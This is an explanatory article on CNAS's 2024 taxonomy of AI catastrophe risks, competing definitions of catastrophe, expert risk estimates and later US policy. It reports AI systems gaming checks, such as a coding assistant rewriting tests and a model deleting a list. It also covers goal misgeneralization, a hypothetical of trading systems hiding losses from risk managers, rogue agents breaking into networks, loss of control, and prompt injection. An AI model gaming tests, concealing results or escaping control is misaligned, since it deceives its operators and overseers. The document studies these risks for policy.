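# CNAS's 2024 Taxonomy of AI Catastrophe Risks and Its Treatment of Misalignment

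## The 2024 report and how it defines a catastrophe

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security and defense think tank in Washington, D.C., published *Catalyzing Crisis* on June 11, 2024. The 42-page report is a primer for policymakers on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or worsen a national catastrophe. Its taxonomy sorts the problems that could lead to such an event into four "dimensions of AI safety": new capabilities, technical faults, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies and states develop the technology. It classes misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of an objective that its makers did not intend, as one technical fault among several. Some researchers object to that placement because they regard misalignment as a distinct kind of danger. Others think that nearly all AI failures stem from the institutions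 around the technology.

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote the primer. Drexel was then a fellow in CNAS's technology program, working mainly on competition between the United States and China, and had done investigative research in Xinjiang. Withers, a research assistant, had been a policy analyst in several New Zealand government departments. Both had backgrounds in policy rather than machine learning, and their primer summarizes other people's research.

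Drexel and Withers (2024) acknowledge the "generous support of Open Philanthropy", an American grantmaker with a long interest in global catastrophic risks, although their primer steers readers away from the most extreme of these risks. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance. An earlier grant had paid for *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig on losing control of advanced technology, and Open Philanthropy later added $400,352 so that he could take its ideas to officials. CNAS's donor list for the year to September 2023 puts Open Philanthropy in the top bracket, $500,000 and above, together with the arms maker Northrop Grumman and an office of the US Air Force.

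The report responded to the public alarm that followed ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022 and that reached 100 million users in two months. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had set up a team to prepare for catastrophic risks, and its competitor Anthropic had adopted a policy tying its safety measures to a model's potential for catastrophe. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that October, and in November 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, affirming that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. The word had become common, and CNAS complained that people used it interchangeably with "existential". Public debate had split between people concerned with bias and discrimination in existing systems and people concerned with human extinction. Drexel and Withers thought that this debate neglected dangers of middling size, such as an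 engineered pathogen or a financial collapse. In September 2023, CNAS had pointed its readers to a commentary in The Messenger (2023) that made a similar complaint, arguing that the regulation then being proposed would miss some of the most acute dangers.

Four terms recur in this debate. *Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, as when a terrorist asks a chatbot for help making a poison. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, caused by a fault in the system or in the way people use it. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended. Most misalignment does little damage, as when a coding assistant rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Misalignment, carelessness or sabotage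 may lead to it. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the two texts with the widest agreement behind them, differ on which outcomes count as loss of control and on how soon to expect them.

### Ranking an event by the response it needs

CNAS ranks crises by magnitude, which it measures by how well a state (a country's government at every level) can respond. An emergency triggers a local response, and a disaster triggers a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response. Its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large losses of life or economic vitality, though none of the definitions specifies a number of deaths. An existential event threatens to overwhelm the combined response of all states and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

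The idea is older than the debate about AI. Scholars of emergency management have long distinguished emergencies, disasters and catastrophes, and the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli drew up six criteria for telling a catastrophe from a disaster. A planning group in Washington State, Washington SCIPT (2016), adopted his concept in full. The criteria include heavy damage to the roads, bridges and fire stations that responders need, and little or no capacity left in the affected jurisdiction. Federal law is similar. Under the U.S. Code, a catastrophic incident may be one that rapidly exceeds what state, local and private authorities in the area can supply. The same statute uses "existential risk" only for human extinction, so a collapse of civilization that left scattered survivors would not qualify as existential under the statute, but it would for CNAS.

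Four events show how the ranking works.

Suppose a storm cuts power to several million people for three days. Utilities and regional authorities restore it, some businesses lose money, and the event is a disaster. If the same storm cuts power for six weeks, and water pumps, hospitals and fuel deliveries fail faster than the national government can make up for them, the event is a catastrophe.

Covid-19 killed a million Americans, which makes it a catastrophe under every part of CNAS's definition, but it fit the older criteria badly. An essay from the Social Science Research Council points out that local leadership stayed largely intact, that the harm came as illness, death and recession rather than wrecked housing, and that neighboring communities could send little help because they had the same trouble. CNAS's wording covers Covid-19 more easily because it is based on response and loss and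 doesn't mention physical destruction.

A nuclear exchange is the hardest catastrophe to classify. CNAS counts an unintended one among the catastrophes that AI might help to cause. That seems right if only a few warheads were used, because other governments would still function and could send aid. A war that used most of the world's nuclear weapons might leave no government able to help any other, and it would then count as existential.

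Human extinction has only one possible place, since nobody remains to respond.

A government can therefore lower an event's place on the scale without reducing the hazard itself, by storing vaccines or keeping spare transformers. This appeals to planners but makes the scale harder for forecasters to use, because the label depends partly on how well officials respond, and nobody can assign it with much confidence before the response has begun. The label also varies by country, so an outbreak that one health ministry contains may be a catastrophe in a neighboring country.

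### Definitions that count deaths and dollars

Legislators and survey researchers have mostly defined catastrophe with numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

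In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a paper on how a first major act of AI-enabled terrorism might unfold. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the threshold for a major act is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. His group chose those figures because certain laws on frontier AI already use them. They define a major terrorist incident, which is a narrower category than a catastrophe.

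*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, uses a far higher threshold. Its top severity grade begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The table also includes a test case, a regional blackout that costs $2 billion and kills nobody.

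| Definition | What it covers | Threshold | Condition on cause | The $2 billion blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | Catastrophe | Highest level of state response; at first unmanageable or mismanaged; large losses | None | A disaster, if regional authorities cope |
| SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | A frontier model contributes by one of the listed routes | Counts if a model contributed by such a route |
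| Saeri and colleagues, June 2026 | Catastrophic harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or civilization-scale intangible harm | None; experts rate each of 24 risks separately | One grade below, "severe" |
| Belfer Center, in Harvard Gazette, October 2026 | Major AI-enabled terrorism | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Terrorism with the help of AI | Counts if terrorists used AI to cause it |

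The MIT group's threshold is 100 times California's in money and 20,000 times in lives, and the gap in lives is wider still because California also counts serious injuries. A legislator who reads that experts expect an AI "catastrophe" therefore needs to know which definition they are using. Low thresholds suit a law meant to make companies assess and report dangers early, while high ones suit a ranking of the worst outcomes. CNAS's definition contains no number, so it cannot trigger a legal duty, since a company could dispute whether the government had "mismanaged" an event. It does cover whether people will get help, which a death toll does not measure.

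*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk (2025)* gives a further definition from China, describing catastrophes as exceptionally destructive events that have lasting effects on many people over a wide area.

### What the MIT panel did and found

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. Janet Egan of CNAS and Casper are among the contributing authors, many of whom also sat on the panel. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

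For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) for the five years to September 2030. An expert who gives 5 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic has an average severity of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is close to the panel's actual mean for its highest-rated risks. The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

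The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within the five years if nothing changes. It put "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, at 21.5%, weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and misalignment at about 17%. With pragmatic mitigation, these estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 9%, and none of the 24 risks dropped below 5%.

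A 21% chance of catastrophic harm does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths, because $100 billion in losses or an outcome such as a total surveillance state also qualifies. Cybercrime losses, for example, may be near the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testers found it too low, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that a global authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. The separate probabilities also cannot be combined into an overall risk. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the categories overlap, the outcomes are probably correlated, and the study did not estimate a joint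 probability.

The choice of experts may push the estimates upward too. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and then rate the risks they work on, are likely to worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters. Four in five of their own experts came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed sharply about how much weight to put on the worst grade for misalignment, and there is no historical base rate to settle the matter. The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

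### Whether catastrophes are the less speculative danger

CNAS says it puts catastrophic risks ahead of existential ones because they are "less speculative" and the capabilities that could enable them are closer to development. In a press release the same day, CNAS (2024) also called catastrophic risks more likely.

CNAS is probably right that catastrophic events are more likely than existential ones, though the evidence is thinner than it looks. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and the chance of a disaster on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Both are far below the MIT panel's figures for harm above its own threshold, which for physical harm is one million deaths. But any event that kills 800 million people also kills one million, so the lower threshold could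 never have come out as less likely. CNAS's categories are mutually exclusive, so testing its claim requires the probability of an event that is catastrophic but not existential. The MIT panel cannot supply that, because its top grade for physical harm combines everything above a million deaths with an "existential threat to humanity".

"Less speculative" is harder to defend, since it can refer to the event or to AI's part in it. Pandemics, market crashes and nuclear near-misses have happened, and the US government already plans for them, while no one has seen a machine end a civilization. But CNAS conceded in 2024 that deep-learning systems, the kind behind ChatGPT, did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any one domain. An AI-made plague was therefore also conjecture at the time, though pandemics themselves are familiar.

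The evidence since 2024 only partly supports CNAS. Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026, AI agents that had gone rogue broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States. The agents came from four developers: Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents are AI systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Casper sees more uncertainty in biology and chemistry, because less research is public and no major incident has occurred. None of the breaches was the large incident he expects eventually, but they are real, small-scale cases of software acting against its operators' wishes, which many people in 2024 would have classed as an extinction scenario.

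The main objection to classifying events by size is that size carries no information about cause. If a bank's staff could not halt an AI trading agent for an hour, that would be an emergency for one firm. If similar agents ran in the control systems of a power grid and returned as fast as engineers removed them, the result might be a catastrophe. A system with aims hostile to human life that no government could ever switch off would be an existential event. The mechanism in all three cases is loss of control. *Converging Risks*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a school of thought that considers loss of control over systems far more powerful than people a main risk, with potentially existential consequences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control alongside biological weapons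 and hacking, and records intent and reach as separate properties of each.

Drexel and Withers list alignment and loss of control among the issues that, in CNAS's view, shape catastrophic risk, rather than confining them to the extreme end of their spectrum. The weak point is their claim that catastrophes are nearer than extinction, which holds only if the two depend on different capabilities. Sometimes they do. A trading algorithm could set off a financial panic without being able to escape its developers' control. But when the cause is loss of control, catastrophe and extinction may depend on the same abilities (working unsupervised for long periods, breaking into computers and hiding what one has done). If so, evidence that these abilities are near is evidence that both risks are near.

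CNAS's defenders can answer that officials need a category they can plan for, and that they can't plan for extinction because no agency would survive it. Catastrophe is a category that officials have an obvious use for. The speakers at *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*, the online panel CNAS held in July 2024 to follow up the primer, included officials from the State Department and from the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The Stafford Act, the main US statute on federal disaster aid, lets a president declare emergencies and major disasters but has no separate declaration for catastrophes, and the Congressional Research Service has set out the case for and against adding one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security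 incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Planning by size works well for relief, because people need the same hospital beds, fuel and emergency money whether a terrorist or a faulty program caused the harm. Prevention depends on the cause, since screening a chatbot's customers for would-be poisoners does nothing about a model that misbehaves unprompted. Loss of control also complicates relief. An earthquake or a chemical attack is usually over by the time help arrives, but a system that people cannot stop is still acting, perhaps on the networks that responders use. The first job would then be to cut it off, and officials would know to do that only if they knew the cause.

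## CNAS's view: catastrophes arise when four kinds of problem combine

CNAS doubts that anyone can accurately predict the most likely AI catastrophes. The danger depends heavily on where people use the technology. A language model that misreads a question does little harm in a homework app but could do a great deal in a bank's trading system or a hospital pharmacy. In 2024, companies and governments had only begun to put the most powerful systems into such places, so even a forecaster who understood the models perfectly would have had to guess which industries would adopt them and with what safeguards.

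Drexel and Withers name some possible catastrophes, such as a financial meltdown set off by AI trading, but they classify the conditions that contribute to catastrophes rather than the scenarios. Similarly, fire inspectors can't say which building will burn next year, so they look for bad wiring and blocked exits, which make any fire more likely or worse. The primer draws these conditions from several fields. Specification gaming comes from machine learning, the lumberjack effect from the psychology of automation, and tight coupling from the sociology of industrial accidents.

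### The 22 issues

Each of the four safety dimensions has a guiding question and a list of issues. The questions below paraphrase CNAS's, and the meanings follow general usage in the research literature.

| Dimension and its question | Issue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities: what dangers come with the new things AI can do? | Dangerous capabilities | Skills that could do great harm, such as designing a weapon or breaking into computers |
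| | Emergent capabilities | Abilities that appear as models grow, without anyone having aimed at them |
| | Latent capabilities | Abilities that a model already has but nobody has yet found |
| Technical safety challenges: how can technical failures make risks worse? | Alignment, specification gaming | Whether a system pursues the objective its makers intended; scoring well on the stated objective by a route they did not want |
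| | Loss of control | People can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what a system does |
| | Robustness | Whether a system keeps working in conditions unlike those of its training |
| | Calibration | Whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
| | Adversarial attacks | Inputs that someone designs to make a system fail |
| | Explainability and interpretability | Whether people can find out why a system produced a result |
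| Integrating AI into complex systems: how can adding AI to high-risk systems disrupt them? | Automation bias | People accept a machine's answer over other evidence |
| | Operator trust | Whether operators rely on a system as much as it deserves, and no more |
| | The lumberjack effect | The more work a machine takes over, the worse people cope when it fails |
| | Eroded sensitivity to operations | Staff lose their feel for what a system is doing from moment to moment |
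| | Deskilling, enfeeblement | People lose skills they no longer practice, and societies come to depend on machines |
| | Tight coupling | One part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in |
| | Emergent behavior | A whole system acts in ways that nobody could predict from its parts |
| | Release and proliferation | Models spread to people whom the developer cannot supervise |
| Conditions of AI development: how do the conditions in which people build AI affect its safety? | Corporate and geopolitical competitive pressures | Rivalry between companies or states rewards speed over care |
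| | Deficient safety cultures | Organizations ignore warnings or discourage staff from raising them |
| | Systemic underinvestment in technical safety R&D | An industry spends too little on research into making its systems safe |
| | Social resilience | How well a society absorbs a shock and recovers |
| | Engineering memory life cycles | Engineers learn from a failure, then forget the lesson as a generation retires |

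Thirteen of the table's 22 issues fall under integration or the conditions of development, which concern the people and institutions around AI systems. Some neighboring entries are similar but need different precautions. If a company trains a larger model and finds that it can write working malware when its predecessor could not, the ability is emergent, and a test before release may catch it. The ability is latent if the company's test missed it and a customer discovers, after the model has been on sale for a year, that a certain prompt or an added tool brings it out.

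### Four faults besides misalignment

A robust system performs about as well on unfamiliar inputs as on the kind it was trained on, but many systems are not robust. A driver-assistance program trained on clear roads, for example, makes more errors in snow or with mud on its camera lens. Tests that repeat the training conditions can miss this weakness. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that language models have improved visibly on benchmarks without matching gains in real-world reliability or performance guarantees. It cites a National Academies report that compares machine learning unfavorably with airplanes, automobiles and nuclear technology in this respect. For catastrophic risk, the timing of errors matters as much as their number. A hospital can manage a system that makes one error in 10,000 decisions if the errors are spread over a year, but not as easily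 if every copy of the system encounters the same unfamiliar conditions and fails at once.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a military program marks 1,000 satellite images as showing a missile launcher, with 90% confidence in each. If the program is well calibrated, about 900 of the images show launchers. If only 700 do, analysts who trust the figure will expect 100 false alarms and get 300. A program can also be well calibrated on average but unreliable in some conditions. If it is right on 860 of 900 images taken on clear days and 40 of 100 taken through dust or cloud, it is right 90% of the time overall but only 40% of the time in dust or cloud. The computer scientist Aaron Roth described the same problem with conformal prediction at a workshop, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence*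 (2023). Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the true one in, for example, 95% of cases. A group that makes up less than 5% of the population could get no correct sets without breaking that guarantee. Developers can calibrate for each group separately, but the groups often overlap. The method also assumes that new data resemble the old, and in a crisis they may not.

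An adversarial attack exploits weaknesses like these on purpose. To fool an image classifier, the attacker works out how the program's answer shifts as each pixel changes, then nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that favors the wrong answer. The picture looks the same to a person, but a hundred thousand tiny changes add up, and the program may label a tank as a school bus. The mathematician Higham (2025) notes in a journal editorial that researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade, and that the robustness of AI systems against hostile users remains a critical concern. Chatbots and agents can be attacked with words, when someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the system will read. Ordinary testing gives little protection against adversarial attacks, because a program that succeeds on 99.9% of random inputs still fails on one in a thousand, and attackers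 will search for the inputs that fail.

Explainability is the ability to give a person usable reasons for a particular result. Interpretability is the ability to understand the inner workings that produced it, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, contrasts neural networks, the type of program behind current AI, with older software. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers can trace such a fault because people wrote the rules the program follows. A neural network learns its behavior from data and stores it in as many as trillions of numbers, so engineers cannot read the code to find out what it will do. This opacity does harm indirectly, by making every other technical fault harder to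 find before an accident and harder to correct afterward.

### Why problems are worse together

CNAS holds that the four kinds of problem are most likely to lead to catastrophe when they occur in combination. This allows for a single fault severe enough to cause a catastrophe alone, and it does not require all four to be present. It also fits the way engineers protect dangerous systems in layers. An alert operator can catch a flawed model's errors, and an automatic limit can restrain a careless operator, so a very large failure usually requires several of these protections to be missing at once.

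This would be a rare coincidence if the problems were unrelated. Suppose that a tenth of trading firms have a model that breaks down in unusual markets, a tenth have staff who no longer check it, and a tenth have no automatic limit on losses. If the problems were independent, one firm in a thousand would have all three. But the same pressure may cause all of them. Suppose instead that one firm in five is racing its competitors, that each problem occurs in 40% of those firms and in 2.5% of the rest, and that the problems are independent within each group. A tenth of all firms still have each problem, but now about 13 in a thousand have all three. An inspector who surveyed each problem separately could not tell the two cases apart. This is the best reason for including competition and safety culture in a list of safety issues, since rivalry between companies does no direct damage but can make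 many faults more common at the same time.

*AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a compatible argument on a narrower subject. It sorts failures into roughly three kinds of problem: robustness (the system meets something unexpected), specification (it pursues something subtly different from what its designer wanted) and assurance (it is hard to monitor and control). The brief also discusses factors that make such failures more likely, including fast-paced operation, and predicts that accidents will do more harm as machine learning spreads to power plants, hospitals, weapons and financial markets.

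The claim that catastrophes arise when these problems combine is still hard to test. Investigators find several causes for almost any large accident, partly because they keep looking until they do. They rarely have records of times when the same problems coincided and no accident followed. No AI catastrophe in the primer's sense has occurred yet, so the evidence comes from smaller accidents and other industries.

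### A market collapse, step by step

The following hypothetical route to catastrophe draws one issue from each dimension. It does not come from CNAS, though CNAS lists a financial meltdown from AI trading as a possible catastrophe.

1. Emergent capabilities. An AI company releases a larger language model. Trading firms discover that it can infer from public price data what other firms are about to sell, although nobody trained it to do so.
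2. Competitive pressures. The first firms to adopt it earn more, and clients begin to move their money. Other firms cut a planned six-month trial to three weeks. Within a few months most large firms run trading systems on the same model.
3. Robustness. Over a weekend, a government unexpectedly defaults on its debt. The model learned from years in which nothing similar happened. On Monday it misreads the first wave of selling as a sign that competitors know of something worse, and it makes the same mistake at every firm.
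4. Tight coupling. Falling prices reduce the value of the shares that firms have pledged against their loans. Lenders' programs demand more security within minutes, and the firms sell whatever they can to raise cash, including sound bonds. Prices fall further, which triggers new demands.

At this point the event is a crash, and it may go no further. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close at 20%. These pauses give people time to think, but they do not cover every market the firms trade in or postpone loans already due. The crash becomes a catastrophe only if the losses reach the banks, healthy companies cannot borrow to pay their staff, and the central bank's emergency lending at first fails to keep up.

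The sequence could also be stopped at any step. If the firms had kept to a six-month trial, a simulated default might have exposed the error. If they had used several different models, some would probably have bought while others sold. If no government defaults, the systems make money for years and everyone concludes that they are safe. A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety when the danger depends on rare conditions.

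Part of the sequence has a precedent. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market fell 600 points in five minutes, as an example of an AI accident. The term "AI" fits only loosely, since the trading programs of the time mostly followed fixed rules. The episode is good evidence that fast, interconnected programs can cause a collapse that nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that such a collapse would last, because the market recovered most of its loss the same afternoon.

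All the trading systems in this example try to avoid losses, as their owners want, so the crash is an accident. With a small change to the third step, it would be misuse or misalignment instead. It would be misuse if a criminal had forged the news of the default to trick the systems into selling, and misalignment if the systems had learned in training to hide their losses from risk managers because hidden losses earned better scores. In either case, the selling, the loan demands and the government's problem on Monday evening would be nearly the same.

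### Where misuse, accidents and misalignment fall

Because CNAS groups issues by where they arise, the familiar categories of AI risk do not match its dimensions. Misuse has no dimension of its own, and three entries in different dimensions cover most of it. Dangerous capabilities determine what an attacker could do with a model, adversarial attacks can turn someone else's system against its owner, and release and proliferation determine who gets hold of a model. Release and proliferation fits poorly under complex systems, because a terrorist who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, does not need to integrate it into anything.

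In CNAS's taxonomy, accidents fall under the technical, integration and development dimensions. A misread X-ray may result from a model that fails on images from an unfamiliar scanner, a radiologist who has stopped looking closely, or a hospital that bought the system in a hurry, and probably from all three. Most of this would count as a robustness failure under CSET's three types of failure, which mainly concern the AI system itself.

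CNAS's taxonomy lists alignment on the same line as specification gaming, which is only one of the ways misalignment can arise, and treats it as one engineering problem among others, alongside robustness and calibration. HSToday gives misaligned objectives their own category, next to structural risks and a joint category for misuse and accidents. CNAS has since moved some way in this direction. *Off Target* distinguishes misalignment from general unreliability and from tampering by an adversary, partly because misalignment can emerge in training without any adversary.

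Loss of control comes right after alignment in the same technical list, but it is an outcome, while most of its neighbors are causes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats it as an outcome that comes in degrees. The paper plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity, and divides them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It also treats misalignment and malfunction as separate causes. CNAS makes none of these distinctions in its single line on loss of control.

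The word "emergent" appears twice in the table, with different meanings. An emergent capability arises in a single model because of its scale, while emergent behavior arises from a whole system of models, people and machinery, so CNAS puts it under complex systems. Such behavior can occur even if every part works as its maker intended, as when several trading programs fall into a spiral of selling that none of them would have started alone. The distinction is clear in the trading example but harder to apply to AI agents. The rogue agents that broke into company and government networks in 2026 could go under dangerous capabilities, alignment or loss of control, and also under emergent behavior if they were acting as a group.

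### What the arrangement gains and hides

A list of conditions is useful because an official can apply it without forecasting anything. A bank supervisor can ask whether the lenders she oversees depend on one model, whether their staff could work for a day without it, and whether anyone has tested it on a market unlike last year's. Different people can address the problems she finds. Developers can improve calibration, employers can keep their staff in practice, and legislatures can fund safety research. Drexel and Withers wrote when chatbots were the most prominent AI systems, but nearly every entry also applies to the agents that followed.

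The table doesn't help set priorities, however, because it contains no ranking or probabilities. It gives the lumberjack effect the same space as dangerous capabilities, and an agency that found all 22 problems in two industries couldn't use it to decide which industry deserved its budget. The MIT panel's estimates for 24 risks are uncertain, but they allow a comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' framework for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), breaks risk down into threat (what might do harm), vulnerability (how exposed the target is) and consequence (how bad the result would be). In those terms, most of CNAS's issues are vulnerabilities. Adversarial attacks and dangerous capabilities come closest to threats, and the taxonomy covers consequences mainly under social resilience.

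CNAS had a fair reason to leave out probabilities, since even the MIT experts could not agree about misalignment and numbers would have been falsely precise. This reason is weaker as a defense of leaving out any ranking, because officials with limited money will rank the issues anyway. Without a stated method, they are likely to favor whichever issue was last in the news.

The table also does not separate intended from unintended harm, whereas *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does. That paper also traces each of its six risks step by step from hazard to harm, so a reader can identify the risks that involve a hostile person and look for the step at which to stop them.

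The table also does not show which issues cause others. Underinvestment in safety research plausibly leads to poor robustness, and poor robustness does not lead to underinvestment, but the table lists both as the same kind of item. The claim that catastrophes arise when problems combine depends on these causal connections, so anyone who wants to use it has to work them out case by case.

### The five recommendations and the 2023 executive order

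CNAS drew five recommendations from its analysis.

1. AI companies, government officials and journalists should use "catastrophic" and "existential" precisely and keep the two apart.
2. The departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, with other agencies, should build on President Biden's 2023 executive order and look more broadly at the risks of integrating AI into fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, finance, nuclear command and critical infrastructure.
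3. Policymakers should support better testing of the capabilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.
4. The US government should plan for AI catastrophes abroad that could affect the United States, and strengthen the country's resilience to them.
5. The United States and its allies should set up international measures to limit catastrophes, for example by extending their work on norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command.

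The recommendations cover some parts of the taxonomy better than others. The recommendation on high-impact fields follows from the integration dimension, the one on testing from new capabilities, and the one on catastrophes abroad from social resilience. None is specifically about the six technical faults, although testing may expose some of them. The recommendations also don't include more spending on safety research, which the industry neglects according to the table, or any relief from competitive pressure.

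This is consistent with CNAS's overall position. Drexel and Withers warn against letting a fixation on worst cases hold back a technology they consider strategically indispensable, and they expect a better understanding of the risks to help the United States move ahead with more confidence. Later work has taken the same line. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), is subtitled *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argues that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive national strategy. The argument is sound where an accident would provoke a public backlash or destroy a valuable system. It is less convincing for a company that gains customers this year by skipping a test that might prevent a disaster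 in five years, which is the kind of company the entry on competitive pressures describes.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the second recommendation on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and about seven months after CNAS published the primer. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and had required agencies to assess the dangers of AI in critical infrastructure and in the making of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three days after revoking it, Trump ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development.

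The new administration's early orders on AI dealt with other matters. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, an official website, lists one on cures for pediatric cancer and one on a national policy framework. Trump was due to sign an order on the security of advanced models on May 21, 2026, but canceled the event because he feared that the text would make the country lose its lead over China. He signed a version on June 2, which the Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) printed in full. The order's opening section credits the administration with removing constraints that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls the order the administration's first action to confront the national security implications of advanced models directly. Another presidential action on the subject,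 the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on September 29.

The June order partly carries out CNAS's recommendation on testing. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, and it cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing. It also creates an official category of "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, systems will be placed in that category based on their cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified benchmark. A model that could help design a pathogen but had weak cyber capabilities would not qualify. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse to help AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair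 software weaknesses. These measures are closer to one item on CNAS's list, dangerous capabilities, than to the broad review of finance, biosecurity and nuclear command envisaged in its second recommendation.

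## The view that misalignment is a danger of its own kind

*Off Target*, a working paper that CNAS published in March 2026, treats alignment as a separate problem, no longer as one technical fault among several, and argues that the government should do the same, with dedicated specialists and tests. Caleb Withers, co-author of the 2024 primer, wrote it with Ethan Chiu, a student at Yale, and Jay Kim, an intern at the think tank Institute for Progress who had managed the production of a textbook on AI safety. They ran no experiments and based their case on results that AI companies and outside researchers had already published.

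On this view, alignment doesn't depend on whether a system's intended objectives are good, so a weapon that faithfully carries out an unjust order is aligned. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment more broadly, as whether a model's behavior represents human preferences or values, and the same weapon might not meet that definition.

### How a system acquires the wrong objective

Engineers train a neural network by letting it try a task, scoring the attempt, adjusting its parameters slightly to make high-scoring behavior more likely, and repeating this many times. The network ends up doing whatever scored well, which can differ from what the engineers wanted. This can happen because the score measured the goal badly, or because the training examples fit more than one goal even though the score was sound.

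A bad measure of success leads to specification gaming. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people trained a robotic arm to grasp an object by watching it through a camera and giving feedback on its attempts. When the hand came between the camera and the object, it looked like a grasp, and the people, who could judge only by what they saw, approved. Blocking the view was easier than grasping, so the training reinforced it, and the arm learned to hover in front of the camera. Similarly, a coding model scored by automated checks may find a way to pass them without writing correct code. One model that was meant to prevent errors in sorting a list deleted the list.

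Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the score is right. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. The coin was always at the right end during training, so getting the coin and going right earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right end. This differs from a robustness failure, in which an unfamiliar course would have made the agent run badly, because the agent could still run the course but went to the wrong place.

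Putting the coin in varied places during training would have removed the ambiguity, but someone would have had to anticipate it. A large language model trains on far more varied material, and nobody can list all the pairs of goals that its training failed to separate. Withers, Kim and Chiu worry about military systems that learn to win engagements without regard for escalation. If none of the simulated battles in training could grow into a larger war, a system that took escalation into account and one that ignored it would earn the same score.

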